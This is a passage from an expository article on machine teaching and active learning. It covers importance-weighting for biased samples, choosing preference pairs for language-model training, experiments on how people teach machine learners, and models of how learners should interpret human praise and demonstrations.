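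A learner that has found one part of a concept may still miss the rest. Suppose a person counts both requests for money and a rare kind of chain letter as spam. A filter that has seen only the requests may confidently classify chain letters as "not spam". Uncertainty sampling then asks about emails near the boundary the filter already knows, such as polite appeals for donations, and the answers don't reveal that chain letters are spam too. Asking about emails on which candidate rules disagree helps only if some rule that fits the answers so far labels chain letters as spam. Otherwise the learner remains certain of the wrong label. Occasionally asking about random emails gives it a chance of finding the mistake, but if one email in a thousand is a chain letter, it takes a thousand random questions on average to reach one.

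### Data that no longer resemble the cases in use

Even where the learner does ask, its questions misrepresent how common each kind of case is. Suppose 90% of emails are ordinary and 10% are borderline, and a filter misjudges 2% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the borderline ones. Its error rate in use is 4.8%. If half the learner's questions are about borderline emails, the error rate among the labeled emails is 16%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that a model trained on such data minimizes its average error over the chosen examples instead of over the cases it will meet in use.

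The remedy is to weight each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In the example, ordinary emails make up 90% of the mail but 50% of the questions, so each gets a weight of 1.8. Borderline emails get a weight of 0.2. The weighted error rate is then 4.8% again. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) builds a learner around this correction. The learner selects cases at random with probabilities that it sets, so the bias in its sample is known exactly.

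The weights need an adjustment when the learner draws from a fixed pool and never asks about the same case twice, because every draw changes the chances of the remaining cases. For the m-th of M questions from a pool of N cases, Farquhar and colleagues derive the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where q_m is the chance that the learner would pick that case at that step. If it picks at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If it labels the whole pool, the weights are also all 1, as they should be.

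The correction works fully only if every case has some chance of being selected. A learner that always takes the single most uncertain case gives the others no chance, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time. Otherwise, the corrected average leaves out the errors on cases the learner would never pick, and no weighting can make up for the missing chain letters. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that even when the weighted sample has the right proportions, the unweighted one does not. A few ordinary emails with large weights may have to stand in for thousands.

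Whether the correction improves training depends on the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped linear regression, where each example shifts the whole fitted line. For neural networks it was often useless and sometimes harmful, apparently because the uncorrected bias keeps the network from fitting its few training examples too closely. The correction is therefore more useful for estimating a network's error rate than for training it.

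### Teaching and asking compared

A teacher who knows the concept can avoid the blind search, but this advantage depends on understanding the learner correctly. Yang and Shafto measured this dependence in a simulation. They used the six possible patterns of four squares with two black and two white. Each of the two concepts was a set of these patterns, and some patterns could belong to both. The learner uncovered a hidden pattern one square at a time and had to infer which concept it came from. The squares were chosen either by the learner, using expected information gain, or by a teacher who knew the right concept.

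Teaching had no advantage when the two concepts shared no patterns, but it did up to 30% better when they shared three, measured by the learner's final confidence in the right concept. A learner working alone can uncover all four squares of a shared pattern and still not know which concept is meant. A taught learner can also consider which squares the teacher pointed to, because someone teaching the other concept would have chosen differently.

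Yang and Shafto then gave either the teacher or the learner a wrong version of the concepts. When the learner had the wrong version, teaching and active learning did about equally well on average, although in extreme cases the taught learner ended with no confidence in the right concept, while the active learner had more than 80%. When the teacher had the wrong version, teaching did 10 to 20% worse than active learning along the way and up to about 10% worse at the end. They conclude that teaching is better when one knows little about how well the teacher's and learner's concepts match, and that active learning is better when one knows they differ moderately. The simulated learners reason perfectly and always assume the teacher shares their concepts, so the percentages probably don't apply to people.

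### Answering a question with a second example

The two approaches can also work together. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021), the learner asks about a case, and the teacher gives its label plus one more labeled example. In the red-square example, the learner asks about the red circle. The teacher answers "yes" and adds that the blue square is a "no", which leaves "red" as the only possible concept after one round.

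They proved that with the best possible choice of added examples, the total number of labels is at most twice the teaching dimension, because the teacher can work through the smallest teaching set even if the learner's own questions contribute nothing. An active learner on its own may need as many labels as the teaching dimension times the logarithm of the number of rules.

Finding the best examples is hard, though. A simpler method is to use a greedy teacher, which always adds the example that eliminates the most rules at that moment. This can hurt the learner, because its next question depends on which rules remain, and an example that eliminates many rules can lead to worse questions. Wang and colleagues constructed cases in which a learner with a greedy teacher needs more labels than the same learner alone.

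In their simulations with images of wasps and weevils and of butterflies and moths, a greedy teacher that could choose any example always reduced the average number of labels the learner needed. They also tried teachers that had to pick either a similar image with the opposite label or a dissimilar image with the same label, which would be easier for a person to interpret. When these teachers could choose only the very closest or most distant images, the learner usually did worse than with no teacher, because the examples mostly repeated what it had already learned from its own question.

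### Choosing comparisons for language models

For a language model, a question is usually a pair of responses for an annotator to compare. The model can generate far more pairs than anyone could judge, so choosing them well might save a lot of work. Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about which pairs are best, and even about whether choosing them helps.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method that requests labels for pairs whose winner is still undecided. For each pair, the method tracks the estimated difference in score and a margin of error. If the estimate is 3 ± 2, the first response has won, and another label would only refine the estimate of its lead. If it is 0.2 ± 0.5, either response could be better. A method that used only the margin of error would choose the first pair, whose margin is larger. The paper's greedy method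 subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and selects the second because its result is higher.

Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also give an experimental-design algorithm whose guarantee depends on the actual pairs, so the guaranteed number of labels is smaller when most differences are large. Their example has d unrelated pairs, all with large differences except one, which has a small difference ε. A method that uses only margins needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With a hundred pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

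They tested the greedy method on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, training only a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model. It predicted held-out choices better than five baselines, including random selection and uncertainty sampling. On artificial data, uncertainty sampling showed the weakness described above, repeatedly selecting from forty hard pairs that all depended on the same combination of features and leaving many easy pairs unresolved. The tests measured predictive accuracy and the scores that other reward models gave the chosen responses, but not which preferences the reward model had learned, such as a preference for honesty or for length.

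Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got their best results from nearly the opposite choice. For each prompt, thirty language models wrote responses, and a reward model with twenty slightly different output heads predicted each response's score and how uncertain that score was. The system then selected two responses, and a large language model judged them in place of an annotator. The two new selection methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for a large predicted gap in quality. The table shows the gains over a starting model that averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks, and over a starting score of 0.290 for reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2:

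| How the pair is chosen | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two new methods produced better models than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset.

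For DPO, choosing the questions the learner is most uncertain about, as is usually advised, did worse than choosing them at random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two responses that clearly differ in quality give a less noisy training signal than two similar ones. But the annotator's choice between clearly different responses is also easy to predict, so it reveals little about what that particular annotator values. DeltaQwen uses no annotators. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model, treats the large model's response as better, and still has the highest average in the DPO column. That suggests the gains come largely from pushing the model toward strong responses and away from weak ones.

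The study measured only benchmark scores. With DRTS, the preferred responses averaged 4.75 on the judge's five-point scale and the rejected ones 1.97. Responses that far apart probably differ in truthfulness, helpfulness and much else, so the preference doesn't show which difference matters, just as choosing a red square over a blue circle doesn't show whether color or shape matters.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) look for disagreement instead. Their model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma from Google, generates sixteen responses to a prompt. A hundred versions of the reward model each predict how likely one response is to beat another, and the system selects the pair with the most varied predictions for feedback. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, it would select the pair "positive" and "Neutral" and skip the pair "Positive." and "Positive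 sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match ordinary RLHF with a billion, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond their data. The choice of questions explains only part of the tenfold gain. Ordinary RLHF collects all its choices before it trains the policy, while the new method updates the policy after every 64 choices and changes the training rule to keep performance from collapsing. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs did much better than ordinary RLHF, though not as well as the full method.

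The choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. The only measure was the win rate against the starting model, scored by the same simulator. A policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would score well on this test, so the result does not show which preferences the policy learned. A simulator's preferences are also consistent, whereas human annotators can disagree, and their pooled ranking can then change depending on which pairs they compare.

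*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from actively choosing pairs instead of picking them at random. The study trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on the models' own responses. Its active method picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied score. This method won no more often than random selection, and each cycle took about twenty times as long. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in training for harmlessness. With a weak judge, that model lost an average of 12 points of accuracy on general benchmarks under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but less than half a point under active selection.

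The source of the responses may explain part of the conflict with ActiveUltraFeedback. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses with large gaps between them, while one model's responses tend to resemble each other. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted their pool to the fifteen largest models, results got substantially worse. But the source of the responses doesn't explain Asghari and colleagues' gains, which also came from a single model's responses. They kept a separate reward model, though, and report that the methods they tried without one were not competitive.

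Oh and colleagues also checked whether a rising win rate meant a better model. With the weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while losing over ten points on general benchmarks. These benchmarks measured general ability, so they did not show which preferences led to the wins. To identify those preferences, researchers would have to test the trained models on pairs that set one preference against another.

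## How well do people choose examples, and can they be helped to teach better?

In theory, a teacher who knows the concept never needs more examples than a learner that asks its own questions, and often needs far fewer. In experiments, even people who know a concept perfectly often choose examples that don't identify it. Advice helps a lot, but many people make mistakes following it.

### Teaching a robot to recognize faces

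*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports four online experiments on how people teach machine learners. In the first, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognize one type of cartoon face. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each. An "angry face", for example, was any face with brows raised at the outer ends and a mouth turned down. The interface highlighted the features that defined the type and labeled every face correctly, so people could go wrong only in their choice of faces. They could test the robot at any time and stopped when they thought it had learned.

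The robot kept a version space, the set of rules consistent with the examples so far, and answered "Not sure" unless all of those rules agreed. Its accuracy was therefore the share of all possible faces it could classify with certainty.

Half the participants got no advice, only the promise of a bonus for whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. The other half got step-by-step instructions for the shortest lesson that teaches a conjunction. They were told to show one angry face, then reverse all the features that don't matter, then change the features that do matter one at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

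| | No advice | Step-by-step advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave examples that identified the concept | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Gave the shortest possible lesson | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Mean accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

Of the people who received no advice, the one who taught optimally described the method almost exactly, and 18 others described at least two of its steps. But many changed one feature at a time even when the features were irrelevant. When faces have 16 features, 14 are irrelevant to whether a face is angry, so changing them one at a time takes 14 extra faces when a single face with all 14 reversed would do. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people teach a machine as they would teach another person, who might lose track if many things changed at once. They also point out that these examples may be optimal for some other learner.

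Khan and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where people taught a cut-off on a line. Most people started with examples from the two ends and worked inward, and nobody started at the boundary, where two examples would have been enough to teach it.

Of the 80 people who received the advice, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed it perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. Most gave the two positive examples correctly but made mistakes on the negative ones, because they had to remember the original face and which features they had already tried. If someone forgets to restore the mouth before changing the brows, the new face breaks both conditions. Its label, "not angry", then shows only that at least one of the two features matters. People followed the advice more closely with 8 features than with 16.

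These are failures of memory and attention, so a better interface might prevent many of them, for instance by storing the earlier faces. Cakmak and Thomaz also suggest letting the learner take over the hard part. After the person gives the two positive examples, the learner would change one feature at a time and ask for the label, and the lesson would be just as short.

### A simpler rule of thumb

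For many learners, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest lesson. The other three experiments therefore tested a rule of thumb, which is to use positive examples that are as varied as possible and negative examples that are almost positive. For a spam filter, the negative examples would be legitimate emails that look like spam.

In the second experiment, 40 people used this rule to teach the faces with 16 features. They taught better than people without advice but not as well as those with the step-by-step version. The rule describes good examples but doesn't specify how many to give, and some participants didn't know when to stop or whether to alternate between positive and negative faces. On the concept with eight relevant features, people given the rule took slightly longer than those without advice.

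The third experiment used photographs of polar bears and other animals, 25 of each. The robot was a nearest-neighbor learner, so it gave each new picture the label of the most similar picture it had seen, judging similarity by color alone. Twenty of the forty teachers were given the rule of thumb. After five examples, the robots taught by people who had the rule were significantly more accurate. By the end, both groups' robots were close to perfect accuracy, because with only 50 pictures even an inefficient teacher could show enough of them.

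People with the rule of thumb more often chose raccoons, wolves and seals in the snow, which are hard for the robot to tell from polar bears. They also often chose one panda that was borderline as a kind of bear but not in color. Although participants knew that the robot looked only at color, some of their choices still reflected their own idea of similarity.

In the last experiment, 40 people taught a computer to recognize the Greek letter alpha drawn with a mouse. They had to draw their examples instead of picking them from a set. Those who were given the rule of thumb drew near-misses of an alpha, finished sooner on average, and trained learners that were significantly more accurate on other people's gestures.

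### Finding out how the learner works

Even without advice, people can learn to teach by watching what a learner does with their examples. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl et al., 2021) tested this with 800 people. Each participant saw a map with areas in three colors and had eight clicks to teach a learner where the boundaries lay. After each click, the screen showed the learner's inferred boundaries and accuracy. Participants taught twelve maps in a row, and the researchers compared their scores with those from random clicks.

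Half the participants taught a nearest-neighbor learner, and the other half taught a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of if-then rules. People teaching the nearest-neighbor learner did no better than random clicks on the first map but then improved quickly. Those teaching the decision tree beat random clicks from the start, but their lead did not clearly grow.

Seeing their earlier clicks also helped people teach. People teaching the nearest-neighbor learner did better than random clicks from the second map on when the screen marked their previous points, but only from the seventh when it didn't. This may be because a nearest-neighbor learner consists only of the points it was given, so people who can see the points can see the model. In a decision tree, the link between a point and a rule is less direct. If so, practice would teach people little about a large neural network,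 where the effect of a single example is even harder to see, though the study didn't test one.

### Letting the person start and the learner finish

Suh and colleagues asked how a learner can benefit from good teachers without depending on them. Let AL be the number of questions an active learner needs and TD the teaching dimension, both for the same permitted error. TD is never larger than AL, because the learner's questions and their answers form a teaching set.

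A person who isn't a perfect teacher has no such limit. Someone who keeps showing prices far below what they can afford could go on forever without revealing their maximum. In the scheme that Suh and colleagues propose, the person may therefore give up to TD examples at the start, and then active learning takes over until the learner has identified the concept. If the person's examples already form a teaching set, the learner asks nothing and the total is TD. If they are useless but correctly labeled, the total is at most

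$$TD + AL \le 2AL$$

Some people fall in between. They give at least one positive example from each region the concept covers, so the learner doesn't have to search blindly for a first one.

The experiment had 481 participants, who taught a robot which car prices they would accept. In one task they would pay up to $19,000, and prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000. Two examples are enough to teach this, $19,000 (yes) and $19,001 (no), while an active learner needs 14 questions. The other task was the range from $1,260 to $1,360, which takes 4 examples or 26 questions. Depending on the group, the person chose all the examples, the learner chose them all, or the person started and the learner finished. These are the results for people who got no advice:

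| | Maximum price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Learner asks everything: labels needed | 14 | 26 |
| Person starts, learner finishes: average labels | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Person starts, learner finishes: smallest teaching set | 19 of 38 people | 12 of 31 |
| Person chooses everything: smallest teaching set | 12 of 38 | 12 of 37 |
| Person chooses everything: stopped too early | 15 of 38 | 22 of 37 |

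When people chose all the examples themselves, their most common mistake was stopping before the examples identified the concept. The mixed scheme prevents this because the learner keeps asking until only one rule is left. It also prevents people from giving more examples than the learner needs. Of the 20 people in the maximum-price task who began with the two ideal examples and were free to continue, 8 added more. In a pilot of the price-range task, one person gave the four necessary prices and then every other acceptable price.

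People gave some of the extra examples because they misunderstood the learner. Everyone had read that the robot was learning a single maximum, but some people also told it the lowest price they would accept, as if it might be learning a range. Others added a price from the middle as a typical case. These examples would make sense for a learner with a larger hypothesis space, or for a person.

Suh and colleagues also tried two kinds of advice that a computer can give without knowing the target. The first showed people the ideal examples for a different price. The second, which they tried only for the price range, was a short tutorial with quizzes on how each example narrows down the possibilities. Both increased the share of people who taught optimally, but the tutorial increased it more. Participants who had seen only the ready-made examples tended to say they had copied them, while some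 who had taken the tutorial could explain why the examples worked.

However, the mixed scheme's guarantee assumes correct labels, and the researchers excluded the 59 people who gave any wrong ones. Across the study, 3.5% of labels were wrong, although the instructions stated the acceptable prices exactly. The rate was 4% when the learner chose the price and 2.2% when the person did. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to cases they didn't pick themselves. The theory leaves out this drawback of active learning, and a single wrong label can permanently misdirect a halving search.

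The other reservation is that counting labels overstates the advantage of teaching. In the price-range task, people gave 17.3 labels a minute when the learner asked and 2.8 when they had to think of the examples themselves. A session took about a minute either way, so good examples reduce the data the learner needs but may save the person little or no time.

### When the teacher's concept changes

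All these experiments gave people a fixed concept to teach. Outside the laboratory, people often work out what they mean while they label. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution and warn that it leads to inconsistent labels. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of someone teaching a model to find web pages about gardening, who at first labels pages about botanical gardens "yes" but later decides that they don't belong. The earlier and later labels then conflict, even though each matched the person's definition at the time.

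Revising old labels after a change of mind is tedious. Simard and colleagues recommend dividing the concept into parts from the start, so that the person labels a page "botanical garden" and decides separately whether botanical gardens count as gardening. The learner gains nothing from the finer labels, but they let the person reverse that decision in one step, however many pages there are. Kulesza and colleagues' structured labeling similarly lets people sort examples into groups under each label, and in their experiments people labeled more consistently with it.

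Some changes to a definition don't match the original groups. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes sorting the affected cases into two sets after a definition changes. A program relabels the cases whose new label it can work out from stored information. The rest are ambiguous, and people label a selection of uncertain and representative cases from among them. In the gardening example, a program could relabel all the pages in the "botanical garden" group, but a person would have to look at a botanical garden's page of tips for home gardeners.

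Annotators changed many of their labels when they repeated a task in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). The 25 annotators marked which of twenty techniques of social influence, such as flattery, appeared in written dialogues. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their technique labels the second time, though the total number of labels hardly changed. Labels for concrete techniques were the most stable. Annotators kept 74.5% of their labels for flattery but only 40.8% for "liking", which they often replaced with a more specific technique.

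The annotators may have become better at the task, or their standards may have drifted. Markiewicz and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because models trained on the later labels did slightly better. With 30 labeled dialogues in its prompt, a language model scored 0.521 for overlap with the annotators' choices when given the early labels and 0.536 when given the later ones. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the later labels instead of the early ones raised its score from 0.268 to 0.275. But the test labels came from the same annotators' main round of work, which followed a session where they could ask questions about the task. The later labels may therefore match the test better because the annotators had settled into a common practice, whether or not it was more correct. Agreement between annotators barely changed from the early labels to the later ones.

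### Contrasting examples that sharpen a definition

If people discover what they mean by a concept when they judge difficult cases, a tool can search for such cases. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, called Mocha. In the paper's example, someone who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between may realize, when asked about grilled cheese, that any filling counts.

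Mocha works with short texts, such as sentences from restaurant reviews. A person labels some of them, and the learner forms readable rules from the labels. One rule might be that "delicious" or "good" indicates a comment on the product. A large language model then writes new sentences that still match the rule but probably deserve a different label. For example, it might turn "Breakfast was delicious" into "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which is about the price. The new sentences appear below the original, with the changed words in black and the rest in gray, and the person labels them too. The method draws on variation theory, the idea that people grasp a concept by seeing one aspect change while the others stay the same.

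In the study, 18 people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. The first produced contrasting sentences without using the learner's rules, the second used the rules, and the third also highlighted the changes. Participants labeled an average of 85 sentences with the third version and about 70 with each of the others. They also felt that they learned more about the data and had more control with the third version, but they did not find it significantly easier to use, and their mental workload was about the same.

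For each person, the researchers also compared a model trained only on the original sentences with one also trained on the contrasting sentences. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score rose for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average went from 0.52 to 0.72. One of the two exceptions hardly changed. The other fell from 0.92 to 0.78, so the extra sentences can hurt a model that is already good. Since the second model had more labels to learn from, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of sentences.

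One participant used well-chosen contrasts to correct a learner's mistake. From the few examples it had seen, the learner had wrongly picked up the word "sister" as a sign that a passage was fearful. The participant noticed this rule and labeled sentences that mentioned a sister but weren't fearful, and the learner eventually replaced the rule with ones about words such as "frighten". If the rule hadn't been readable, the participant might not have known there was anything to correct.

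The participants' own definitions also changed. One decided that "service" should include remarks about the staff. Another added the label "product" to a sentence about service because, for a business like a doctor's office, the service is the product. The researchers see this as people refining their concepts, and some of it clearly was. But participants also used their label for the original sentence as an anchor for the new ones. One said they would have labeled a sentence only "sad", but the previous context led them to add "fearful". A tool that chooses which contrasts a person sees can influence the person's definition as well as reveal it. The study can't separate the two effects, because it scored each model against the person's own final labels.

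### How giving feedback affects the teacher

Teaching also changes what people think of the model, and they often use that impression to decide whether to continue and which mistakes to look for. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this effect. In all of them the system was right 80% of the time and never changed, although some participants believed it was learning from them.

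In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in 90 photographs. Some only said whether the result was right, while others also corrected it by deleting or drawing boxes. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that making corrections lowered people's trust and their estimates of accuracy. The new paper's abstract repeats that conclusion, but the evidence in this experiment is weaker. Trust didn't differ significantly between people who made corrections and people who didn't, and the difference in estimated accuracy just missed significance. Those who made corrections did say the system had changed more for the worse, but that difference was only just significant. The experiment also reused the earlier study's data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent test.

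With all groups combined, people gave lower estimates of accuracy after the third set of photographs than after the first. Believing that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's decision, and some also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. This time, people thought the system was getting better, including those who had given no feedback.

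Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A missed face is an obvious mistake, and people remember it. It is partly a matter of opinion which words best indicate a topic, so people may gradually come to accept the system's choices. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary subjectivity on its own, because the text system also explained its decisions and the face detector did not.

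In the text experiments, a teacher who judged the model by impression would have seen progress where there was none and might have stopped too early, as many people did in the car-price study. Testing the model on cases not used for teaching would have shown that its accuracy was still 80%.

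## How should a model interpret what a human teacher does?

A person who says "good" may mean that an action was exactly right, or only that it was better than the last attempt. A model therefore needs an assumption about how people use praise, and the rule it learns from that praise depends on the assumption.

### Three readings of praise

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) treats praise as a reward to maximize. Its learner, TAMER, predicts from past feedback how much praise each action will earn in a given situation and takes the action with the highest prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the immediate response because an attentive trainer has already taken an action's later effects into account.

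Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as a label that marks an action right or wrong. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and a share C of labels match what the person considers the best action, the probability that the action is right is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C at 80%, one "right" label gives a probability of 80% and two give 94%.

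MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, read praise as a judgment that an action beat the learner's usual conduct. Their method, COACH, assumes that feedback follows the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the learner's current policy, Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following π, and V is the value of following π from the start. Praise makes an action more likely and scolding makes it less likely, whatever feedback the action received earlier.

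Suppose someone is training a robot dog to cross a garden. Running through the flower bed is worth 0 points, the long way round 6 and the short path 10. The person's feedback is the points for the route the dog tries minus the points for the route it usually takes. The table shows how each method interprets the same three pieces of feedback, assuming TAMER averages the feedback for each route and C is 80%.

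| Usual route | Route tried | Feedback | TAMER: predicted praise | Policy shaping: chance of being right | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower bed | long way | +6 | long way 6 | long way 80% | long way more often |
| long way | short path | +4 | long way 6, short path 4 | both 80% | short path more often |
| short path | long way | −4 | long way 1, short path 4 | long way 50%, short path 80% | long way less often |

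The methods disagree after the second piece of feedback. TAMER rates the long way higher, because it earned more praise earlier, when the dog was performing worse. Policy shaping rates the two paths equally, and COACH shifts the dog toward the short path. After the scolding in the last row, all three agree, but a TAMER learner might never receive that scolding, because it would have gone back to the long way, and under this rule a dog that takes its usual route gets no feedback.

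Early praise can also outweigh later corrections in policy shaping. If the person had praised the long way three times while the dog was learning it, the probability that the long way is right would be 98%. Three scoldings would then only bring that probability back to 50%.

### Do people praise improvement?

The example assumes the kind of feedback that COACH expects. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves, but they hadn't tested it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In two practice runs, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the same acceptable detour, and the researchers compared the groups' responses to its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

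People gave that step an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −10.8 if it had been good, and −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along. So whether people praised or scolded the same step depended on what the dog had done before, which neither TAMER nor policy shaping allows for. The advantage function doesn't fit perfectly either, because it predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that keeps behaving the same way. People seem to have scolded that dog for failing to improve.

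Teachers also change the kind of feedback they give over time. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games, with one person teaching the other by text message. The teachers first described what mattered in the game, then shifted to evaluating the learner's play as scores rose.

A learner can lose a skill if it treats relative praise as a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave it many quick rewards for staying. When it later saw both objects, it correctly stayed, and they gave it one small reward. It then drove forward, because that reward had lowered the reward it predicted for staying below the reward it predicted for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. One of the researchers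 used COACH to teach the robot five behaviors, each in under two minutes.

However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's feedback expresses rewards, right-or-wrong judgments or advantages. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three.

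Griffith and colleagues used a program as the teacher in their tests. It aimed to mark only the best action as right, which avoided the problem of a teacher praising a halfway step and later withdrawing the praise. With frequent, error-free labels in a small Pac-Man game, policy shaping achieved 77% of the possible improvement over unaided learning, while converting the labels to rewards achieved 54%.

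When annotators compare two responses from a language model, they remove part of the ambiguity in their feedback, because the comparison shows which response they judged the preferred one against. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show what the annotator was comparing the response to, and an annotator who has seen the model improve may give a 5 to a response they would once have given a 7.

### Literal and pedagogic teachers

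In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a person demonstrate how to walk to a destination. The robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on grass is too. A literal teacher just does the task well, so if grass is allowed, they are as likely to take the grass as the pavement. A pedagogic teacher chooses actions that reveal the objective, so if grass is allowed, they walk on it to show the robot that it is.

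If d is a demonstration and r a reward function, the literal teacher chooses with probability

$$H_0(d \mid r) \propto e^{r(d)}$$

The literal learner assumes such a teacher and reasons backward from the demonstration. With all reward functions equally likely at the start, that gives

$$R_0(r \mid d) \propto H_0(d \mid r)$$

The pedagogic teacher favors demonstrations that would lead the literal learner to the truth, and the pedagogic learner assumes a pedagogic teacher:

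$$H_1(d \mid r) \propto R_0(r \mid d), \qquad R_1(r \mid d) \propto H_1(d \mid r)$$

Suppose that nobody walks on forbidden grass, and that people walk on the pavement half the time when grass is allowed. Seeing someone on the pavement then raises the literal learner's belief that grass is forbidden from 50% to 67%. Under the formula for the pedagogic teacher, the teacher walks on allowed grass three times out of four, so the pedagogic learner's belief rises to 80%. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, the pedagogic teacher *always* walks on allowed grass, so seeing them on the pavement once makes the pedagogic learner certain that grass is forbidden.

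Either learner can be wrong about its teacher. A literal learner infers too little from a pedagogic teacher's choice of the pavement, while a pedagogic learner with a literal teacher infers too much, because it treats a random choice of route as if it were meant to teach something.

### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan proved that assuming too much teaching is never the better of the two mistakes. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that teacher and learner share. From the lowest payoff to the highest, the four pairs rank like this:

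$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each step follows from a definition:

- The literal learner is the best possible response to the literal teacher, so no other learner does better with that teacher.
- The pedagogic teacher does at least as well with the literal learner as the literal teacher does.
- The pedagogic learner is the best possible response to the pedagogic teacher.

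To put numbers on this, suppose the robot can later take a shortcut across the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and costs 1 if it isn't. Both cases are equally likely, and the pedagogic teacher always takes allowed grass. The literal learner takes the shortcut even after seeing the person on the pavement, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 points outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1. The pedagogic learner takes it only after seeing the person on the grass. The average payoffs are:

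| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Literal teacher | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The proof compares the two mistakes, but which learner to build depends on what share of people teach. In this example, the pedagogic learner does better on average when more than a third of them do.

The proof also holds when the teacher is irrational, as long as their teaching helps the literal learner at least as much as simply doing the task would. The learner has to meet a much stricter condition. It must respond perfectly to the kind of teacher it assumes, which requires an accurate model of how people teach.

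### A test with human demonstrations

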